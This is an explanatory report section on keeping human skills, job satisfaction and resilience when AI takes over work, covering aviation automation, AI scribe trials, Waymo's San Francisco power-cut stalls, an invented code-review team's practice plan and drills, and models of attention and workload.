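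In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually. Three years later, the Office of Inspector General found that the FAA could not tell how often pilots did so, or whether the advice had made any difference. FAA officials estimated that automation was in use 90 per cent of the time, but had no industry-wide data to confirm it. Only two of the nine airlines that the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions.

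Formal tests did not fill the gap, because pilots could use automation in many of them. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid mistakes. Pilots' own accounts were also a poor guide to their skill. In a 2010 study described in the audit, 80 per cent of 30 experienced airline pilots said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Using only basic instruments, the pilots averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 out of 5 on manoeuvres for which the FAA standard was 4. New rules were due to add more manual flying to simulator training by 2019, so these findings don't describe airlines today.

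*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends that surgeons follow aviation's example by deliberately maintaining and periodically testing their competence without AI. The reactor rules look like the better model because they combine a minimum amount of practice, regular testing and a supervised return for people who fall behind. Gan and Gan propose the same combination for people who check work, but they base the minimum practice on a detection target instead of a number of hours.

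### A practice plan for the review team

All figures in this plan are invented. The company decides that 20 of the 200 daily changes can't wait until the checker returns. At 25 minutes each, these take 500 minutes, so two engineers can handle them. The company has four of its ten engineers keep practising without the checker, to allow for holidays and resignations.

1. Each of the four spends half a day a week reviewing about ten changes without AI. Some are old changes with known faults, and the others are current ones that the AI checks afterwards.
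2. They learn the right answers the same day.
3. The company logs every change they review unaided, and tests them without AI every three months.
4. If their combined detection rate over recent tests falls below 85 per cent at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, they practise for a full day a week until it recovers.
5. Anyone who misses a month reviews changes alongside a practised colleague for a day before covering outages again.

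The half-days add up to 800 hours a year, or 4 per cent of the team's working time. This is poor value if the only danger is a one-day outage. The 20 urgent changes contain 0.4 serious faults on average, so over five outage days the practice would prevent less than one miss a year. The main benefit is having people who could teach the other six if the checker were unavailable for months, and who can tell whether its results are still right while it is running.

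The company could reduce the group to two if it found a second checker that passed the same tests and shared no supplier, data centre or underlying model with the first. Improving the existing checker would be a weaker reason to reduce the group, because it would not help when that checker is down.

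## Checking the effect on job satisfaction

The practice plan works only if experienced engineers stay with the company. If a new arrangement catches more faults but makes the job dull, they may leave or stop trying, and the company will lose the skills it meant to keep. The same AI can make one person's job better and another's worse, depending on which parts of the work it takes over.

### Five features of a job

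Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham (1976) proposed the best-known explanation of why some jobs motivate people more than others. Researchers still refer to it, for instance in *AI in the Workplace* (2026), a paper on AI and meaningful work. The explanation uses five features of a job:

- **Variety:** the job uses several different skills.
- **Whole tasks:** the person does a piece of work from start to finish.
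- **Significance:** the work matters to other people.
- **Discretion:** the person decides how to do it.
- **Feedback:** the person finds out how well they did.

People rate each feature from 1 to 7, and a formula combines the ratings:

motivating potential = (variety + whole tasks + significance) ÷ 3 × discretion × feedback

Suppose a job scores 5, 3 and 4 on the first three features, 4 on discretion and 2 on feedback. The first three scores average 4, so the job's motivating potential is 4 × 4 × 2, or 32. Raising feedback from 2 to 4 doubles this to 64, while raising variety from 5 to 7 increases it only to about 37. The multiplication is an assumption, so the formula is more useful for finding a job's weak points than for forecasting how satisfied people will be.

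If AI takes over drudgery, the rest of the job should score higher on most of these features. If it takes over the part people value, the job has less variety and fewer whole tasks. If people only check its output, they also lose discretion and get little feedback on their own ability.

People disagree about what counts as drudgery. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) quotes a technical writer who was glad to leave proofreading and fact-checking to AI and concentrate on "higher-value work". In the same paper, a copywriter whose agency required AI said that it took some of the "spark" out of writing and that they now put less energy into it.

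### Approving what the AI has written

In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) tested three ways of sharing the same job with the same AI. On the first day, 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story without help. On the second day, they each wrote another with ChatGPT 3.5, under one of three randomly assigned arrangements. Some only approved or rejected what the AI produced, from the first idea to the final edit. Others planned the story themselves and left the drafting and editing to the AI. The rest worked with the AI at every stage.

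The students who only approved the AI's output were the least satisfied on the second day. They also expressed less pride in their stories, and one felt "super removed from the content of the story". Their average rating of the process's flexibility fell from 5.10 to 4.31 out of 7, with no comparable fall in the other groups. All three arrangements took about the same time, so giving up control did not save these students time.

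The differences in satisfaction between the groups were no longer statistically significant once Hosanagar and Ahn allowed for each student's ratings on the first day. Raters also thought the approvers' stories were worse than those of students who worked with the AI throughout, so some approvers may have disliked the result more than the process, and a better model might have left them happier. Hosanagar and Ahn expect people to still want control as AI improves, but accept that approving output may suit routine work that people don't enjoy anyway.

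### Returning to work without AI

People can enjoy handing work to AI and still find the work less meaningful. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment in which about 270 professionals did a writing task similar to their usual work. Some wrote without AI, some used AI to develop their own ideas, and some copied and pasted its answer. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

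After the first task, people who had copied reported up to 29 per cent more enjoyment and satisfaction with the result than those who had written by hand. But they felt nearly 20 per cent less ownership of the work and found it nearly 10 per cent less meaningful. After the second task, they were 21 per cent less satisfied with the result than people who had written by hand both times. Those who had used AI to develop their own ideas largely avoided these losses.

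A manager who asked only about enjoyment, and only in the first week, could therefore conclude that copying was good for morale. But the experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, so it can't show whether people would feel the same after months of copying.

Wu, Liu and colleagues found a similar drop in four experiments with more than 3,500 people, reported in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (2025). Participants did tasks such as drafting emails and brainstorming. Some had AI for the first task but not the second, and others worked alone on both. People who moved from AI to working alone felt more in control, but also more bored and less interested in the work for its own sake.

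According to Fortune (2025), the researchers attribute the drop in motivation to AI making people feel disconnected from their tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because motivation fell just as people regained control. The second task may have seemed tedious after an easy first one. The same contrast could affect the four engineers who practise without the checker for half a day a week, so the company should ask them separately how they find these sessions.

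### Burnout among doctors with AI scribes

Few doctors chose medicine to write notes, so the work an AI scribe takes over is close to pure drudgery. Two randomised trials measured its effect on exhaustion or burnout. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), described earlier, covered 238 physicians and two AI scribes. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) covered 66 practitioners in Wisconsin, who received a scribe in week 1, 7 or 13, in random order.

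| | Change with the scribe | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion, first scribe (0 to 4) | −0.32 | −0.55 to −0.08 |
| Exhaustion, second scribe (0 to 4) | −0.23 | −0.46 to +0.01 |
| Burnout, Wisconsin (1 to 5) | −0.44 | −0.62 to −0.25 |

Only the second scribe reliably shortened the time physicians spent on notes, but exhaustion fell at least as much with the first. Physicians may have felt less exhausted because they could look at the patient instead of the screen. Part of the drop may also come from their expectations, since they all knew whether they had a scribe.

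The Wisconsin trial also measured professional fulfilment, which rose by only 0.14 on a five-point scale. The p-value was .04, but the researchers had set a threshold of .025 because they were testing two main outcomes, so they did not count the rise as significant. The share of practitioners with high fulfilment went from 26 to 42 per cent, but a small average rise can produce a large change in that share if many people start just below the cut-off. Removing a chore probably makes a job less exhausting without making it much more fulfilling, so a company should ask about exhaustion and fulfilment separately.

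Other studies have similar findings but are easier to misread. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 volunteers tried two scribes in turn. Burnout fell with both, although time spent on records outside working hours hardly changed. The trial compared the scribes only with each other, so it doesn't show how much burnout would have fallen without either.

In the largest study that Gong and colleagues reviewed, the share of clinicians with burnout fell by 21 percentage points within six weeks, but this study also had no control group. Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025) reports that only about 30 per cent of users at the hospital group studied answered the six-week survey, and 22 per cent the twelve-week one. If clinicians who disliked the scribe were less likely to reply, the fall would look larger than it was.

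Gong and colleagues pooled three studies and estimated that scribes roughly halve the odds of burnout. But they also calculated that the effect in a new workplace would probably fall between a 94 per cent reduction in the odds and nearly a fourfold increase, a range that is wide because there were so few studies. They rate the certainty of this evidence as low.

### Liking the tool and liking the job

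Office workers and programmers use AI for more than chores, and there is less evidence about their satisfaction. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a field study of software developers, most participants were satisfied with their AI tools and none said they were dissatisfied. But nearly half disagreed that AI made their work more fulfilling, and participants were on average neutral about whether it improved their motivation. Asking staff only whether they like the checker will miss how it affects their feelings about the work itself.

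*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) includes a survey in which workers reported how generative AI had changed their satisfaction at work. To answer, they had to guess how they would have felt without AI, and people misjudge even how much time it saves them. The survey found no link between the time people saved and how much more they produced, and suggests that some of the saved time became leisure. If so, AI could make people happier at work until managers notice the spare time and give them more work.

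A large randomised trial would give better evidence, and *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) shows that one is feasible. In that study, 66 firms gave an AI assistant to about half of 7,137 workers, chosen at random, to see how it changed their work patterns over six months. Researchers could add questions about satisfaction to a similar trial.

One widely repeated result should not count as evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper, reported that an AI tool made 82 per cent of scientists at a materials laboratory less satisfied with their work. In 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the author had been a student, announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

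### Writers who see AI as a rival or a collaborator

Attitudes to AI may also affect job satisfaction. Varanasi and colleagues surveyed 403 professional writers and measured how much they saw AI as a rival and as a collaborator on separate seven-point scales, since a writer can see it as both. Each extra point on the collaboration scale was associated with 0.12 of a point more job satisfaction, while rivalry had no significant association with it. Each extra point on the rivalry scale was associated with 0.23 of a point more effort to maintain skills.

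According to the paper's summary, collaboration with AI leads to long-term skill deterioration, but the paper's results don't show this. Writers who saw AI as a collaborator reported no significant difference in overall effort on skills, and slightly more effort on thinking skills. The survey also measured reported effort on skills, not how well people could write unaided.

Writers who scored high on both rivalry and collaboration with AI reported putting the most effort into their skills, but those who felt collaboration without much rivalry were the most satisfied. Varanasi and colleagues suggest designing AI tools to encourage some rivalry. A manager should hesitate to do this, because it might make the job less pleasant and nobody has shown that it preserves skill.

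The survey questioned everyone only once, so it can't show whether seeing AI as a collaborator makes writers happier or whether happy writers are readier to see it that way. Writers may also be both happier and friendlier towards AI because it handles only their dull work. The survey leaves out anyone who had already quit, and those are the people a worried manager most needs to hear from. The attitudes and background characteristics together explained only about 5 per cent of the differences in satisfaction.

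### Does having a say help?

People tend to prefer controlling the level of automation themselves, though the National Academies committee notes that the evidence is limited. People can also prefer having control during a task without being more satisfied with their job. In the bargaining game described earlier, players liked the advisor best even though they did better with the delegate.

Most of the related evidence doesn't separate the effect of having a say from the effects of other factors. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* describes studies in which employees found work more satisfying when they worked directly with AI, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the results. Any of these could explain the difference. Hosanagar and Ahn varied which parts of the writing the AI did, but no student chose an arrangement, so their experiment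 didn't test the effect of choice.

The company could separate the effect of choosing from the effect of the task itself by adapting the method Hilburn and colleagues used, in which a computer copied the switching times that people had chosen. It would first pair engineers who want to hand over the same kinds of change. One engineer in each pair, selected at random, would decide which kinds the AI handles, and the other would get the same allocation without being asked. Since the AI would do the same work for both, a difference in satisfaction would suggest that having the choice matters. To test the effect of the task itself, the company would instead decide at random which kinds of change the AI handles.

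No such experiment on job satisfaction appears to exist. Until one does, the case for giving engineers a say is that they know which parts of the job they would miss.

### What to ask the review team

The details in this table are invented, like the rest of the example.

| | Advisory | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | 20 changes a day each, mostly ordinary | 3 hard changes a day each, plus other projects |
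| Whole tasks | Every review from start to finish | The same for 3 changes; no sight of the rest |
| Significance | No change reaches customers without an engineer | Engineers matter only for the changes they see, though these may be the riskiest |
| Discretion | Engineers decide everything, but may feel bound to follow the AI's marks | Engineers decide on a few changes, and the AI selects them |
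| Feedback | Customers' complaints reveal some misses | Little, unless the company reports results |

Neither arrangement is clearly better on the five features. Delegation cuts each engineer's reviewing from four hours a day to one. Someone who finds ordinary reviews tedious will probably welcome this if the three hours saved go to interesting projects, but not if they go to reading the AI's logs. Someone who likes knowing the whole program may prefer the advisory arrangement, as long as the job doesn't become confirming the AI's marks. Feedback is weak in both, but the monthly report of missed faults suggested earlier would improve it with little extra work.

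Before the change, the manager should ask each engineer:

1. Which parts of reviewing would you be sorry to lose, and which would you gladly give up?
2. What would you like to do with the time the AI saves?
3. From 1 to 7, how satisfied are you with your job, how exhausting is it, and how meaningful?

The manager should repeat the third question, in the same words, after three months and again after nine, because the early enjoyment may fade. It is also worth asking the engineer then what it is like to work without the AI, and which changes they would take back from it or hand over to it.

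The company can put these questions to the two groups of five that it set up to compare skills, but averages from such small groups will be imprecise. If satisfaction varies as much among the engineers as it did among the writers, the difference between the groups will have a margin of error of about 1.5 points on the seven-point scale. The engineers' explanations will be more useful than their scores. No survey of a team of ten is fully anonymous, so someone other than the team's manager should collect the answers and also talk to anyone who has left.

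## Preparing for outages and unfamiliar situations

The example company has so far prepared mainly for outages of the checker. Those preparations would help little if the checker approved faulty changes while seeming to work, received code unlike anything its developers tested it on, or referred far more changes than usual to the engineers.

### Four kinds of trouble

The examples in this table are invented.

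| Trouble | Example | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is unavailable | The checker is down for a day | People who can do the urgent work, and a rule for what can wait |
| The AI errs without warning | The checker stops recognising one type of fault | Checks that don't depend on the AI |
| The situation is outside the AI's design | A new product uses a programming language that nobody tested the checker on | Known limits, and someone with the authority to stop the AI |
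| Many requests for help arrive at once | The checker refers 150 changes in a day instead of 30 | Spare people, and a way to reduce or postpone the requests |

Errors that trigger no warning can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the checker starts approving one seriously faulty change a day but still refers the usual 30 changes to engineers. An engineer rereads 10 of the 170 approved changes each day, chosen at random, and catches 75 per cent of the faults in them. The chance of finding the bad change on a given day is 10/170 × 0.75, or about 4 per cent, so the first discovery takes 23 working days on average. If the company also ran a set of known faulty changes through the checker every morning, it could find the problem within a day, but only if the set included that type of fault.

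Unfamiliar situations can also develop slowly. The National Academies committee describes "concept drift", in which the relationship between an AI system's inputs and the right outputs changes over time. The checker might be reliable when the company buys it but less reliable two years later, even though no one has changed it.

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) sort failures by mechanism. In an elementary failure, part of the automation itself breaks. In a systemic failure, the automation works as its designers intended, but wrong data or unusual circumstances lead to a bad result. In an interaction breakdown, the design does not suit the people using it, for instance because it hides which mode the automation is in. A systemic failure contributed to the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, when a faulty altimeter gave a reading near ground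 level and the automatic throttle cut the engines' power as if the aircraft were landing.

The systemic category is probably the most useful for the company, because it draws attention to what the checker receives. A checker that reads last year's billing rules will make mistakes even if nothing in it is broken. Other researchers object that the categories overlap and mix causes with effects. A surge of requests also fits the categories poorly, since every part may be working as intended. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* suggests that such a list may not show how to prevent failures but could help testers look for hazards.

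### How long a takeover takes

To take over from a machine, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, decide what to do and do it. They must finish all four steps between the first sign of trouble and the point when it is too late to prevent harm. In a hypothetical example, a car travelling at 30 metres a second warns its driver 210 metres before a blocked lane, which leaves 7 seconds. If the driver takes 2 seconds to look up, 3 to understand the traffic and 1 to decide, only 1 second remains for braking or steering.

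Researchers have studied this sequence most closely in automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, they were not holding a device, they had taken over before, or the warning used sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) found that drivers in a simulator took from about 2 to 26 seconds when nothing was urgent, so a system designed around the average driver will leave many people too little time.

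Drivers who respond quickly when asked to take over from automation may still respond badly. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' warning. Those with less time decided sooner but generally drove worse. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after resuming control. The time until a driver touches the wheel therefore measures only a small part of the takeover.

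Some cars let the driver look away from the road but may ask them to take over. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers one type of these cars, requires the car to bring itself to a stop if the driver doesn't respond. Normally, it can't start doing so until at least 10 seconds after the request. Few drivers have used these systems, and Handelsblatt reported in January 2026 that Mercedes-Benz was leaving its own out of the revised S-Class. Robotaxis have no driver to take over. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven American companies the office questioned use remote staff to help their vehicles, and that none would disclose how often. Several companies design their cars to stop, typically at the roadside, if the cars can't reach those staff in time.

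### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car would first send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it could proceed, and wait for the answer.

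The times below come from Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator (2026) and from text messages described in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Traffic lights begin to fail; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble |
| About 3 pm | Power cuts at Waymo's own facilities; some cars start returning to the depot |
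| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 8:24 pm | The chief executive tells the mayor that the places he listed are clear, and had been since before 7 pm |

The surge of requests is well documented, but only by Waymo, which has not published how many there were. Waymo's first public account of the surge, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), adds that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

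Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo notes that ordinary traffic caused some of these stops and that in more than 96 per cent of them the car drove on by itself. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases and that an ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes. Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic.

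The number of remote workers on duty that night is also unclear. Waymo told a city hearing in March that it has about 70 at any given time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the same figure for February, when the fleet had 3,000 cars, which works out to one worker for about every 43 cars. This is enough if cars seldom need help and rarely at the same time, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

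An invented example shows how fast a queue can grow. Twenty workers who each take 30 seconds per answer can handle 40 requests a minute. At 20 requests a minute, they are busy half the time. If the rate rises to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 4 minutes, a new request waits 2 minutes, and after 15 minutes it waits 7.5. Even if the rate then falls back to 20, the workers need another 15 minutes to clear the queue. On a street, waiting cars also hold up other cars, which may then need help themselves.

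CBS News gives another explanation, that the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. Waymo's filing does not mention this. The difference matters because extra staff would help with a queue but not with a lost connection.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The timeline mostly supports this, since Waymo kept the service running for almost an hour after requests surged. But the software contributed by generating so many requests. Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes should help people notice and understand the problem sooner, but somebody still has to decide to stop the service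 in time.

Answers would need to be accurate as well as fast. The Markey report cites a federal investigation of another incident, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Workers rushing through a long queue might make more such mistakes.

### Losing an AI service at work

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services were down or badly degraded for more than four hours. According to OpenAI, new monitoring software overloaded the system that manages its servers. Engineers soon identified the cause but could not remove the software at first, because they needed the overloaded system to do it. The example company's fallback could also fail at the same time as its checker, for instance if both need the same login service.

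OpenAI's account does not show what happened to people who were using the services for work, but an earlier interruption gives some evidence. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, and the company blocked access there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries. It estimated that the Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks increased.

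In a later version of the study, with more than 36,000 programmers, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The early figure of one half is therefore a poor guide to the effect of an outage. ChatGPT was also only four months old when the ban began, so people had had little time to lose skills or reorganise their work around it.

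### Spare capacity to adapt

Waymo's changes prepared it for another power cut, but the next disruptions were different. On 4 July 2026, holiday gridlock left Waymo cars with flat batteries (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*). In November, cars stalled in flooded streets (Engadget, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The same month, California barred Waymo from its freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that cars had again entered closed construction zones, despite corrective measures after similar incidents in May.

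The engineer David Woods has long argued that a longer list of planned responses can't solve this problem. In slides published by the FAA (2022), he distinguishes robustness, the ability to handle disruptions that designers have modelled well, from being "prepared to be surprised". In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), Woods calls a system brittle if its performance collapses when events push it past its limits. A resilient system can keep working past those limits by finding new resources, changing how it works or dropping less important goals.

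On this view, the remaining capacity to respond is what needs monitoring. Woods calls a system saturated when current demands have used up that capacity. A team can look equally successful at 50 and 95 per cent of capacity, but at 95 per cent a small extra demand will overwhelm it. Waymo's cars had no notable trouble for about five hours after the first lights failed, which shows that good performance reveals little about how much capacity is left.

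Woods describes three ways in which systems break down, and the San Francisco case has elements of each:

- **Responses fall behind events.** Requests arrived faster than remote workers could answer them.
- **Groups work at cross purposes.** The city had trouble reaching Waymo, and firefighters and police had to move two cars themselves.
- **People keep using an outdated approach.** Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet.

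In *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), Woods adds that people need to be free to act on their own initiative and willing to help each other's teams. Pressure to follow procedures strictly discourages both. For the software company, this could mean letting any engineer hold back a release without permission, and arranging for other teams to lend people in an emergency.

The theory rests mainly on case studies from settings such as hospitals, spaceflight and internet companies. Predicting whether a team will cope is much harder than calling it resilient or brittle afterwards, and nobody can calculate how much capacity an unknown event will require. But the company can measure its spare capacity on ordinary days, counting only engineers who could drop their other work and who still know how to review.

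Planned responses also remain useful. Before heavy storms in November 2026, Waymo talked with the city for several days and then withdrew its cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This kept them from blocking flooded streets. Stopping early works well for anything that can wait a few days, including most of the company's software changes but not urgent ones.

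### Testing for surprises

After the power cut, Koopman argued that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the study of drone operators described earlier, called for backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. But it isn't clear what would count as proof. The National Academies committee found little research or guidance on testing how people and AI perform together at the limits of what the AI can do. It considered several new methods promising but wanted more evidence that they work. One of them disturbs a simulated team and measures how the people and machines react.

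Some internet companies test themselves by deliberately causing small failures while their services are running. Woods describes how they then review what happened without blaming anyone, to learn which skills and tools helped. The company can do something similar in three ways:

1. **Unannounced outages.** Someone switches off the checker, which tests whether people notice and can reorganise the work.
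2. **Planted faults.** Known faults, in changes that can't reach customers, test whether the checker and the engineers find them.
3. **Surges.** A large batch of referred changes arrives within an hour, which tests whether people get help or postpone work before the queue becomes unmanageable.

Tests should take place where people work. The committee cites an AI system for detecting eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that emerged only there.

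A drill that follows the same script every time gradually becomes a test of a planned response. People are also often poor at detecting their first automation failure and better at detecting later ones, so the first drill may be the best indication of how a real failure would go. Each later drill should include something new. Even then, drills can't prove that the team could cope with any surprise, but they can reveal weaknesses for the company to fix.

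### A drill for the review team

All details and figures here are invented. The company uses the delegated arrangement, and four of its ten engineers practise reviewing without the checker. Everyone has agreed to take part in drills but does not know the dates.

The drill runs from 1 to 5 pm in a copy of the review system, using old changes that the team has not seen. The real checker keeps running out of sight. Two of the six engineers who aren't practising know about the drill and handle the real checker's referrals, which take about 300 of their combined 480 minutes. A drill leader can stop the exercise at any time.

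1. At 1 pm, the checker stops returning results, without an error message. Twenty urgent changes are waiting, along with ordinary ones that can be left until the next day.
2. At 3 pm, 12 more urgent changes arrive from a product that nobody on the team has reviewed. The drill leader also calls away one of the four practised engineers.
3. The 32 urgent changes include 8 with known serious faults.

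| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time to notice | Someone reports the failure within 10 minutes |
| Time to act | Practised engineers are reviewing urgent changes within 15 minutes |
| Longest wait | Someone opens every urgent change within 2 hours of its arrival |
| Detection | Engineers find and correctly name at least 6 of the 8 faults |
| False alarms | They reject no more than 3 of the 24 sound changes |
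| Backlog | At 5 pm, no urgent change lacks a decision, and nobody has released a change unread |

The second step is designed to exceed the plan's capacity. At 25 minutes per change, the 32 urgent changes take 800 minutes. If the four engineers start at 1:15, they can do 420 minutes of work by 3 pm, which leaves 380. The remaining three have only 360 minutes between them before 5 pm, and changes to unfamiliar code may take longer than usual.

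They can't meet the backlog mark by following the plan, so they have to change the plan. They might borrow one of the four other engineers who are free, or ask the owners of the new product which changes could wait until morning after all. The drill leader should accept any safe solution and record when the team realised it would run out of time, because a team that realises this at 3:10 has far more options than one that realises it at 4:50.

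The detection mark is a rough measure because it rests on only 8 faults. A team that normally catches 85 per cent of faults would reach the mark about nine times in ten, a team that catches 75 per cent about two times in three, and a team that catches only 40 per cent about one time in twenty. As with the skill tests, the company should combine results from several rounds before drawing conclusions.

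The company can act on the time and backlog results straight away. If nobody reports the failure for 40 minutes, the company needs a better alert. If the engineers notice quickly but wait for a manager's permission to hold releases, it should give them that authority. If they have to rush the last changes, it needs more people who can review without the checker, or fewer changes that count as urgent.

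In this drill the checker stops responding rather than giving wrong answers, so the drill does not test how the team handles an error that comes without warning. In the next drill, the copied checker could keep running but approve faulty billing changes, to measure how long the team takes to notice.

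## Choosing a model to predict the effects

A drill shows how the review team copes under its current arrangement, but a model could forecast how the team would cope under one the company hasn't tried, or after another year with the AI. The National Academies committee called for such models in 2022. Several existing models cover part of the problem, and which one is useful depends on what the company wants to know and how far ahead it needs to forecast.

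| Question | Time covered | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| Will someone notice that the AI has failed? | Seconds to minutes | Attention |
| How busy will people be at each moment? | Minutes to hours | Task load |
| Which division of work deserves a trial? | One task or project | Simulated team |
| Does this person know what is going on? | Minutes | Body signals |
| When does a skill need refreshing? | Weeks to months | Forgetting curve |
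| How much work should a firm leave to its staff? | Years | Investment |
| Where will reliance and skill end up? | Months to years | Feedback |

### Noticing that the automation has failed

NASA funded three software tools that predict how people respond when automation fails unexpectedly. All three use a model of visual attention called NSEEV, which predicts that people take longer to notice a signal if they are busy or if the signal is faint, unexpected or far from where they are looking. The tools add other inputs to the model and apply it to different jobs.

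The first tool rates designs for the computer that guides an airliner along its route. A designer enters the layout of the displays, the modes the computer can be in and what makes it switch between them. The tool flags likely problems, such as a mode change that the pilot didn't ask for and may not see. It treats a change as probably missed if the pilot hasn't noticed it within 5 to 10 seconds. Five raters used the tool on three designs and ranked them in the order that experts had predicted. This is weak evidence, because a random ranking of three designs would be right one time in six, and the test didn't measure how well pilots performed.

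The second tool covers the remote control of a robotic arm on a space station. It predicts that an operator using the autopilot will look less often at the display that would reveal a wrong movement, because the arm moves smoothly and the operator doesn't expect a failure. In an experiment with 36 trained people, more automation improved routine performance and worsened the response to a failure. The correlation between the predicted and observed responses was 0.97, but it was based on only three pairs of numbers, one for each degree of automation. Three unrelated pairs would show a positive correlation at least that strong about one time in 13.

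The third tool simulates someone who controls the arm while also looking after a life-support system. Its user enters the degree of automation, how reliable it is, how noticeable a failure would be, and whether the failing aid gives wrong advice or none. In the experiment that tested the tool, the aid unexpectedly gave no advice. Across four conditions, predicted and observed times correlated at 0.99 for detecting a fault and 0.88 for repairing it. These are the best results of the three tools, but a high correlation doesn't mean the predicted times are right. Predictions of 20 and 40 seconds would correlate perfectly with real times of 60 and 120. The test also left out wrong advice, the failure that would worry the software company most.

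The company could use an attention model to compare two ways of announcing an outage, such as a small grey label in the corner of the screen and a banner across the change under review. The model would not help if a checker approved a faulty billing change, because nothing on the screen would look different.

### How busy a switch keeps people

A task-load model predicts how demanding the work is from moment to moment. An analyst lists the tasks, says when each occurs, and rates its demands on sight, hearing, thought and movement. A program combines the demands of simultaneous tasks and adds extra demand when two of them compete for the same ability. Rowan (2023) used IMPRINT, a US Army program of this type, to model a set of flight tasks in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*. The demand was 11.3 for keeping a marker on target by hand, 1.7 for watching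 the automation do it, and 16.9 for answering a radio call.

Rowan checked the predictions in three experiments with 40 people each. The model correctly predicted that people would find the work harder when there were more events to deal with or when they did the tracking by hand. But it included no added workload for switching between manual and automatic tracking.

In the third experiment, the tracking task switched between the person and the automation three times during a 20-minute session. People's pupils were wider in the 5, 15 and 30 seconds after a switch than in the same period before it, but the difference was no longer significant over 60 seconds. Rowan concludes that a switch raises workload for up to about 30 seconds, even when it gives work to the automation. Performance didn't measurably change around the switches.

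The 30-second figure is approximate. The 60-second period includes the first 30 seconds, so a short-lived effect could disappear from the average, and the experiment doesn't show exactly when it ended. Pupil size was also an unreliable measure of workload elsewhere in the experiment. Rowan's summary lists smaller left pupils in the easier periods, but the averages in the text are 3.45 millimetres for easy periods and 3.40 for hard ones.

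Fifteen of the 40 participants did not immediately notice that automatic tracking had started, although they had trained for it and the display gave six cues. A person who hasn't noticed a switch may still be doing work that the automation has taken over, so an attention model and a task-load model work best together.

Rowan then added each switch to the model as a task with a demand of 7.6. This raised the predicted average workload for a session by 1.1 to 2.3 points, from about 29. Rowan chose the value from the program's standard ratings after seeing the results, and did not test the revised model on new people. For reviews that take 12 minutes or more, half a minute of extra effort hardly matters. The time an engineer needs to understand a half-finished review probably matters more, but these experiments did not measure it.

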